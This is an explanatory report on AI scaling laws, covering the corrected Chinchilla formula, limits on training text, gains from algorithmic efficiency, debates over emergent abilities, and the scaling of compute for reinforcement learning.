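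The new fit gave an exponent of 0.51 for parameters and about 20 tokens per parameter. One of the lead DeepMind researchers confirmed the cause of the original mistake: the team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller number led the fitting program to stop too early. This also explained an implausibly narrow confidence interval, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. Rounding one exponent in the published formula from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made its predictions even worse.

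*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports a second recovery of the chart data, with an exponent of about 0.50 and an interval more than forty times as wide as DeepMind's. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that DeepMind's reported parameter counts differed from a standard calculation by up to 15%, but that either set of counts gave a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model's count, or subtracting a fixed number, affected the result more. Subtraction made large compute budgets appear to need fewer tokens per parameter, much as in the 2020 rule.

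The figure of 20 tokens per parameter still depends on the training text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the text is better. There is stronger evidence that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate.

### What the mistake cost

The corrected formula gives a rough estimate of how much compute the early models wasted. The last column of the table gives the compute each model would have needed to reach the same loss with the best division between model size and text. The calculation assumes that DeepMind's formula also holds for other developers' text and methods. Microsoft and Nvidia developed Megatron-Turing NLG.

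| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Compute used (petaflop/s-days) | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 3,640 | 2,200 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 5,800 | 2,900 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 9,900 | 3,400 |

By this estimate, GPT-3 wasted about 40% of its compute, Gopher half and Megatron-Turing NLG two-thirds. The waste grew as developers kept adding parameters without adding text. A model twice the best size, trained on half as much text, wastes only about 16%. Even the largest loss in the table is small compared with the growth of training runs. Their compute grows fivefold a year, so it triples in about eight months, which is enough to make up for wasting two-thirds of it.

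The correction did not overturn the second claim of the compute-centric theory, at least for loss. Porian and colleagues used their corrected rules to choose the size and settings of a 901-million-parameter model, then trained it with more compute than any of their earlier runs. Its loss fell on the predicted curve. However, DeepMind's curve differs in shape from OpenAI's because it includes an irreducible loss. With the corrected constants, ten times as much compute removes about a third of the loss above that floor. At Chinchilla's scale, this lowers the total loss from about 1.97 to 1.92, or less than 3%, whereas OpenAI's 2020 law predicts an 11% reduction for every tenfold increase.

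### Text as a constraint

Under the 2020 rule, a developer could increase compute a millionfold with only 42 times as much text, while the 2022 rule requires a thousand times as much. If compute grows fivefold a year, the text has to grow about 2.2-fold a year, compared with 1.5-fold under the old rule. An organisation that wants to lower loss by spending more money therefore has to find text as well as chips, and the fourth claim of the theory leaves out this need for text.

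OpenAI had plenty of text when it trained GPT-3. It had collected about 500 billion tokens, and it used less than half of its filtered web pages but went over Wikipedia more than three times because it considered the quality higher. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run with Grok 4's compute, about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would need roughly 41 trillion tokens, about 80 times what OpenAI had collected for GPT-3. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues were already calling for more work on collecting data, and they expected larger datasets to help only if the quality was high.

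By November 2026 Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, could write that high-quality text, not compute, limits the pretraining of large language models. Developers commonly respond by training on their best text several times, but each pass teaches the model less. The researchers describe this with a formula for effective data:

D = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))]

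U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes, and R* measures how slowly repetition loses its value. R* was 14.6 for models with 100 different tokens per parameter. At that value, four passes are worth about 3.7 passes over fresh text, and 20 passes are worth about 11.6. More passes can never raise the total above 15.6. Huang and colleagues tested only up to four passes, on models with fewer than a billion parameters, so the figures for heavy repetition are extrapolations.

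Compute can therefore replace some of the missing text, but with diminishing returns. The same researchers tried a modified transformer that feeds the network's last internal result for one token into its input for the next. It used about 1.2 times as much compute per token as an ordinary transformer of the same size, but matched its performance with up to 47% less text.

### Smaller models, trained for longer

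The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. It doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model after training, which is about 2 operations per parameter for every token processed or generated. A developer who expects heavy use can save money by training a smaller model on more tokens than the ratio suggests.

Under the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half Chinchilla's size, could reach the same loss if it trained on about 3.65 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training would take 30% more compute, but each token processed in use would take half as much. After the model had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for its users, these savings would equal the extra training compute, and further use would bring a net saving. A model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not reach Chinchilla's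 loss with any amount of text.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models far above the ratio as deliberately "overtrained" to make them cheap to run. Huang and colleagues collected the figures for 257 models whose developers had published both counts:

| Type of model | Median training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Under 1 billion parameters | 6,800 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
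| 10 to 100 billion | 210 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1,640 per active parameter |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters, called active parameters, for each token. The token counts include repeated text. These medians are 10 to 340 times the 2022 ratio, but they cover only models with published figures.

Long or repeated reasoning strengthens the case for small models. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied models that try each problem several times. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a large model succeeds 50% of the time, and a model a quarter of its size succeeds 20% of the time. The small model can make four attempts with the compute the large one uses for one, which gives it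 a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of succeeding at least once.

Roberts and colleagues fitted this trade-off to 106 models on eight tasks and found that the best models were much smaller, and trained for much longer, than the 2022 rule recommends. They then trained some models this way, and these beat models with the usual ratio given the same compute for answering. All of their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. They also counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, so the advantage is useful only where someone can tell which answer is correct, for example by running a program or checking a proof.

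## How much of the progress came from better algorithms

OpenAI's 2018 post named algorithms, data and compute as the drivers of AI progress, but measured only compute. Two years later, Danny Hernandez, a co-author of the post, and Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, measured progress in algorithms. They chose a level of performance and tracked how much compute a network needed to reach it. A new design that reaches the same level with half the compute is twice as efficient.

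### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used AlexNet's score on the ImageNet photographs as the target: the correct label had to be among a network's top five predictions 79.1% of the time. They trained AlexNet and its successors, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each needed to reach that score. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made the same computation about 11 times cheaper over that period.

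Some later networks learned faster, and some did less arithmetic per image. GoogLeNet did 2.6 times as much arithmetic as AlexNet in each pass through the images but needed 11 times fewer passes, so its training took 4.3 times less arithmetic overall. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet, and each pass took half as much arithmetic.

The result depends on training details. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through the data but was within 0.3 percentage points of its final score after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. For the later networks, lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later fitted a statistical model to ImageNet results and found a halving time of 9 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*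 (2026). Their 95% interval, from 4 to 25 months, includes OpenAI's estimate of 16.

Hernandez and Brown found faster gains in translation and games:

| Task | Earlier system | Later system | Reduction in compute | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61-fold | 3 years |
| Translation | GNMT (Google's 2016 system) | Transformer | 9-fold | 1 year |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8-fold | 1 year |
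| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five, retrained | 5-fold | 2 months |

The periods are short, and in both games a single laboratory was improving its own system, so these rates may not last or apply elsewhere.

The method also misses the progress that first makes a level of performance possible. Hernandez and Brown thought that scaling up DQN, the Atari program, to match AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute or more. Nobody would train such a system, so the measurements never include this kind of gain.

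### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compares this calculation to adjusting dollars for inflation, because the same amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

By 2018 the compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, and the best network for matching AlexNet was 25 times as efficient. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two:

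300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

By this estimate, matching the largest systems of 2018 with the methods of 2012 would have taken 7.5 million times AlexNet's compute. That is about 23 doublings, of which between four and five came from better algorithms. The rest came from the 300,000-fold increase in compute, which Hernandez later attributed to cheaper chips (three doublings) and higher spending (about 15).

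Hernandez and Brown called the estimate speculative. It applies an efficiency gain from image recognition to a trend that ended with programs for board games. They thought a 25-fold gain was probably too low, because efficiency had improved faster in translation and games.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied about 231 models, using their scores for predicting text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. Few of the models had reached exactly the same loss, so the researchers could not simply compare pairs as Hernandez and Brown had. Instead they adapted DeepMind's formula for loss, replacing the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D with effective quantities that grow over time:

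N_eff = N × 2^(t/T_N) and D_eff = D × 2^(t/T_D)

Here t is the time since a reference date, and T_N and T_D are doubling times that the researchers estimated from the data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so its doubling time T_C follows from the other two:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

For example, if better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months even if nobody built a larger model.

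Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, that interval implies an efficiency gain of between about 190-fold and 17 million-fold.

The researchers' own illustration, which combines the ten best versions, estimates that better algorithms brought a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, which is slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings. A second method, which averages each factor's contribution over the different orders in which the factors can be added, attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to larger models and more text. Both methods attribute more of the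 progress to compute than to algorithms, though their estimates of its share agree only roughly.

Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain as large as 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, between any models in their data. Newer models also tended to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of greater size. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho later reported a serious objection from the researcher Parker Whitfill, which is that the formula assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, the growth rate might be up to nine times lower.

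### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers, replaced modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same loss. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

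The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformers' line is steeper on a logarithmic graph of loss against compute, so their advantage grows with compute. Removing the improvements made to transformers since 2017 moved the line but hardly changed its slope.

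Extending the lines to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, gives these gains over an LSTM:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
| OpenAI's rule for model size to DeepMind's | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured in doublings, and both matter more in larger training runs. For a run of only 10¹⁶ operations, the decade's algorithmic progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over ten years.

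This is a long extrapolation. According to Epoch AI's post, the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 figure. A small error in either slope would change the 352 considerably, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The evidence that the advantage grows, a measured change from 7.9 to 29, is stronger than the evidence for how large it becomes.

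### Why the credit is hard to divide

Suppose, for example, that an old method needs 10 times as much compute to match a new method's run of one petaflop/s-day, and 1,000 times as much to match its run of a million petaflop/s-days. A developer starts with the old method and one petaflop/s-day, and ends with the new method and a million. Matching the final system with the old method would take a billion petaflop/s-days.

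If the developer changes the method first, the new method multiplies effective compute by 10, and the extra hardware then multiplies it by 100 million. If the developer adds the hardware first, it multiplies effective compute by a million, and the new method then multiplies it by 1,000. Measured in powers of ten, the new method accounts for one-ninth of the gain in the first case and one-third in the second. The average is two-ninths, but averaging is only a convention for dividing a gain that required both changes.

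The choice of baseline causes a similar problem. A mixture-of-experts transformer is about twice as efficient as an ordinary one at any size. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a developer who uses this design every year and only adds compute. The developer's efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

Forecasts often treat algorithmic progress as independent of growth in computing power. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms to estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that multiplying them is wrong because algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case it describes, even a large improvement in algorithms brings only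 limited gains until developers have enough compute to use it.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effect of better data from that of better model designs by training small models with the published methods and public text collections of different years. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved performance as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute. They measured performance on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, which suited the newer text collections better, and careful filtering may matter less for large models. Patel and Han also thought the main value of better designs was to keep very large runs stable and affordable, which small experiments can't show.

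Estimates of the yearly gain from better algorithms differ widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale, and its main method gives a sixfold gain per year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach each score on an index. Its estimate is 60-fold per year as a weighted average over the scores and 16-fold as a median.

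| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Easy tests, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Predicting text, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many tests combined | 6-fold |
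| MIRI | Lowest compute for each score on an index | 16- or 60-fold |

The higher estimates come from tests of ability, which also reflect gains from better data and from training after pretraining. Ho's best guess in 2026 was a combined gain of roughly tenfold a year from all of these, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

Compute still seems to matter most for the best models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of their progress to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in its data, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5-fold. But it found that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same ability, so a company could buy a great deal of compute and still lose to a rival with better methods.

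### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for work on learning by trial and error, argued from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into a system. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and a more general method overtakes the system once computing becomes cheap enough.

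In chess, researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, when programs succeeded through search and self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of detecting edges and shapes. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much compute they get.

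In "The Bitter Lesson," Sutton did not claim that ideas are unimportant. Search and learning are ideas, and so is the transformer, whose growing advantage over the LSTM fits the lesson. But the essay's evidence is a set of famous successes. It omits the general methods that received plenty of compute and still failed, so developers can't use it to decide which method to scale up.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" only partly supports OpenAI's case for raising capital. Sutton expected compute to become available because its price keeps falling, and anyone can benefit from that by waiting. OpenAI wanted to buy compute before it became cheap. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold each year. At that rate, a laboratory with a fixed budget would wait almost six years for ten times as much compute. The essay suggests that general methods will eventually outperform the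 alternatives, but not that having that compute six years early is worth ten times the price.

### Hooker's case against scale

Sara Hooker, a former head of the research group Cohere Labs, disputes that more compute reliably improves performance. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asked whether bigger is always better, because governments had begun to regulate models by their training compute. In her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that scaling has diminishing returns.

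Hooker's main evidence is that small models now beat much larger ones. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, repeats two of her examples: Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker found the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, also reject the assumption that increasing scale improves performance.

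These examples compare parameter counts, which are a poor guide to training compute because a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the roughly 1,000 tokens per parameter that is usual for its size, takes about 4 × 10²³ operations, more than GPT-3 did.

Small models may also depend on large ones. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's post cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and took 3% of the compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that distillation is the main reason a given quality of answer has become so much cheaper. If so, progress in small models depends partly on developers continuing to build large ones.

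Hooker's examples also compare new models with old ones. They show that methods and data improved, but they don't rule out that a larger model built with the new methods would have been better still. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay from December 2024, had already called it premature to declare model scaling dead.

Her argument is stronger when directed against the value of having more compute than competitors. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's current model in about two years. The leader therefore has to keep spending to stay ahead.

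In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that a lead in compute will come to matter less. Under DeepMind's corrected formula, a developer with ten times as much compute as a rival gets a loss about 0.05 lower at Chinchilla's scale, but only about 0.02 lower once both have a hundred times as much compute. That would weaken the case for outspending rivals, unless such small differences in loss still noticeably affect what a model can do.

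Ilya Sutskever, one of the OpenAI researchers who extended the compute graph in 2019, has also shifted his emphasis from scaling to research. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026. The company he founded after leaving OpenAI had raised $3 billion by then.

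## Whether lower prediction error brings greater ability

Scaling laws predict a language model's loss, but users and investors pay for what a model can do. The theory's second claim, that performance improves predictably with compute, therefore depends on how loss relates to ability.

Suppose a model must write a ten-token answer, such as a line of code, and gets credit only if every token is right. A loss of 1.00 per token corresponds to a 37% chance of getting each token right (e^(−1) = 0.37). If those chances are independent, the model gets all ten right about 0.005% of the time (0.37¹⁰).

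| Loss per token | Chance of one correct token | Chance of ten correct tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.50 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.20 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

Lowering the loss from 1.00 to 0.50 raises the score by less than a percentage point, while lowering it from 0.20 to 0.10 raises the score by 23 points.

These losses are measured on the answer alone, whereas scaling laws usually give the average loss over a large body of text. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, a model that goes from a 5% to a 100% chance of getting those tokens right lowers its average loss by only 0.0003. Kaplan and colleagues saw differences of about 0.05 between runs of the same small model, so a graph of average loss would not show that the model had learned arithmetic.

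### Predicting GPT-4's coding results

OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's programming results as well as its loss. The test was HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and the pass rate is the share of attempts that produce a working program. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the developers fitted this formula to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

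OpenAI recorded its predictions of GPT-4's performance before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The formula only works on problems that every small model can solve at least occasionally, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. It therefore can't predict when a model will first solve a problem that no smaller model can. It also predicts an average of logarithms, which doesn't determine the overall score. Two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10% have the same average logarithm as two with pass rates of 30%, but the average pass rate is 50% for the first pair and 30% for the second.

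OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. In one test, Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Among smaller models, performance had fallen as size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. As compute increases, scores on tests of these abilities stay close to random guessing and then rise well above it.

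| Ability | First model to show it | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last row is good evidence that scale helps. GPT-3 had failed that test, and its developers suggested that its design or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM had a broadly similar design but succeeded with about eight times the compute. Still, nobody could have predicted from GPT-3's flat scores that eight times the compute would be enough. The amount of compute at which scores jumped also differed between families of models. On a set of arithmetic problems, it was about 2 × 10²² operations for GPT-3 and 10²³ for Google's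 LaMDA.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. As in the ten-token example, they said, the chance of getting each token right improves smoothly, but a score that requires every token to be right stays near zero and then climbs. They found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities that others had identified in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the correct choice first.

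"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether sudden jumps in ability come from how ability is measured. When the score counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved gradually with model size. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. A short test can easily miss this, because a model with a true success rate of 0.7% has about an even chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test.

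Some jumps in ability remain when the scoring method changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, scored exam questions by the probability that the model gave to the correct choice, which can change gradually. Performance still improved only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests checking any claimed jump with different scoring methods, prompts and subsets of questions, and looking for a mechanism inside the model.

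Users also often need strict scoring, because an invoice with one wrong digit is still wrong. A smooth measure can show early that an ability is developing, but a buyer cares about when the model becomes reliable enough to use.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports some success in predicting when a model will gain an ability. Its method detects an internal change that comes before the ability, then forecasts a range for when the ability will appear. In two tests on new kinds of training run, the ability appeared within the predicted range in 10 of 10 cases in one test and 9 of 10 in the other. The method raised no false alarms on 33 models that the researchers had prevented from learning the ability. However, the models were small, and the researchers had to know in advance which ability to look for and which internal change came before it.

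### Predicting benchmark scores from compute

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend. The sudden jumps were also improvements, but a simple formula could not have reliably predicted them. The experimental setup mattered too. Scores on one set of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another that used a different model design, question format and number of answer choices.

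Loss predicts ability better when the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, describes a finding that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when their loss is equal, even if their size, design and training settings differ. This helps a developer plan a larger version of an existing model, but it helps less over several years because developers keep changing their data.

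Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss and predicted test scores directly from compute. The team, at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at a fixed ratio of text to model size, and fitted a curve for accuracy Q on each of 12 tests:

−log Q = A / C^α

The researchers first corrected multiple-choice scores for guessing, so that on a test with four choices, a raw score of 25% counts as zero and 62.5% counts as 50%. They then fitted curves to the scores from smaller training runs and used them to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest, on school mathematics problems, was 5.6. Predicting loss first and then converting it into a score worked less well, because the errors in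 the two steps add up.

That accuracy is useful for planning the next model. But Krajewski and colleagues left out scores less than five points above chance when they fitted the curves, so the method works only after an ability has begun to show. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network trained to predict scores from earlier results. The network's average error on 66 tests was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve.

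Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied thousands of models after post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a usable product. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated an upper limit, the score that only the top 2% of models would beat. At 10²⁴ operations, the limit was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems. They then checked whether newer models stayed within these limits. On four of six tests, the share that did was within two percentage points of the predicted 98%. In mathematics, the limit kept rising because developers were getting more out of the same pretraining compute.

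Most of these checks extended only about three months ahead. The results support the theory's second claim for familiar tests and modest increases in compute. Someone financing a data centre that will take years to build needs to know which new abilities it will make possible, and none of these methods predicts that.

### GPT-4.5 and the slowdown debate

In late 2024 people in the industry began to say that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains. The Information reported in November that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that May, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

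At the NeurIPS conference in December, Sutskever said that pretraining as people knew it would "unquestionably end" because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet to supply data. This fits DeepMind's 2022 result that training text has to grow about as fast as model size. Sutskever suggested that AI agents, machine-generated data and more compute at inference might come next.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks". Some users liked its writing and broad knowledge, while others thought the improvement too small for the price. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o.

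OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 solved 37% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. But OpenAI had already reached 74% with a different method, training a model called o1 to reason at length before answering (*Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024).

GPT-4.5 did not show that the scaling laws had failed. OpenAI never published the model's loss, so outsiders can't tell whether it missed the predicted curve or followed it without bringing the abilities people wanted. A modest improvement would also be unsurprising, since under the corrected version of DeepMind's formula, ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers loss by less than 3%.

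In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, although Epoch AI estimates that it took less compute to train. Epoch AI attributes this to new post-training methods that could replace about nine-tenths of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training to match a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train with the older methods. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and competitors were catching up.

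Sutskever went further in the November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel in which he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He doubted that increasing scale a hundredfold would transform everything. He thought models generalise much worse than people. He also thought developers may choose training problems with the tests in mind, which would make high scores overstate a model's usefulness. He still expected research to need "big computers", but pointed out that AlexNet had used only two GPUs. Sutskever has an interest in this view, since his company has far less money for compute than OpenAI.

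### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

OpenAI extended the theory when it found two more uses of compute that improved results. One is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. The method suits mathematics and programming because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one or run the code.

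Reinforcement learning needs no new text written by people, but it does need a model that sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that a group of 16 attempts includes a success is less than 2%. If it solves the problem once in ten attempts, the chance is 81%. Better pretraining can therefore make reinforcement learning more productive.

In the o1 post, OpenAI published two graphs of accuracy on the AIME, measured as the share of problems that the model solved with a single answer to each. Both plot accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale. One graph shows compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other shows compute used for reasoning at test time. On both, accuracy rises fairly steadily each time compute is multiplied by a given factor.

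The graphs are evidence that more compute helped, but their horizontal axes have no numbers, so readers outside OpenAI can't work out how much compute another ten points would take. The graphs also cover only one competition, whose numerical answers are easy to check.

OpenAI (2025) extended the claim when it released o3. It had used about ten times as much compute for both training and reasoning, and reported the same "more compute = better performance" trend it had seen in pretraining. Its charts compare performance with cost on the AIME and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On the 2025 AIME, o3 did better than o1 at the same cost. This comparison is useful to customers, but it doesn't separate the effect of more training from the effect of better methods.

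Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-shaped curve describes these gains better than a power law:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate, R₀ is its starting value and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and B is the steepness. Suppose that R₀ is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1:

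| Compute | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 × C_mid | 23.6% |
| C_mid | 40.0% |
| 10 × C_mid | 56.4% |
| 100 × C_mid | 59.6% |

The second and third rows each add 16 points, but the last adds only three. A developer who had seen only the first three rows might expect the next to add another 16.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested how far ahead such curves can predict results. Both the S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis fitted past results almost perfectly. In mathematics, their predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute of those results, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. By contrast, OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with a ten-thousandth of its compute, so the evidence that returns are predictable is much weaker for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

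Reinforcement learning also grew from a very small base. According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. It cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. After that, developers could sustain that growth only by greatly increasing the whole training budget.

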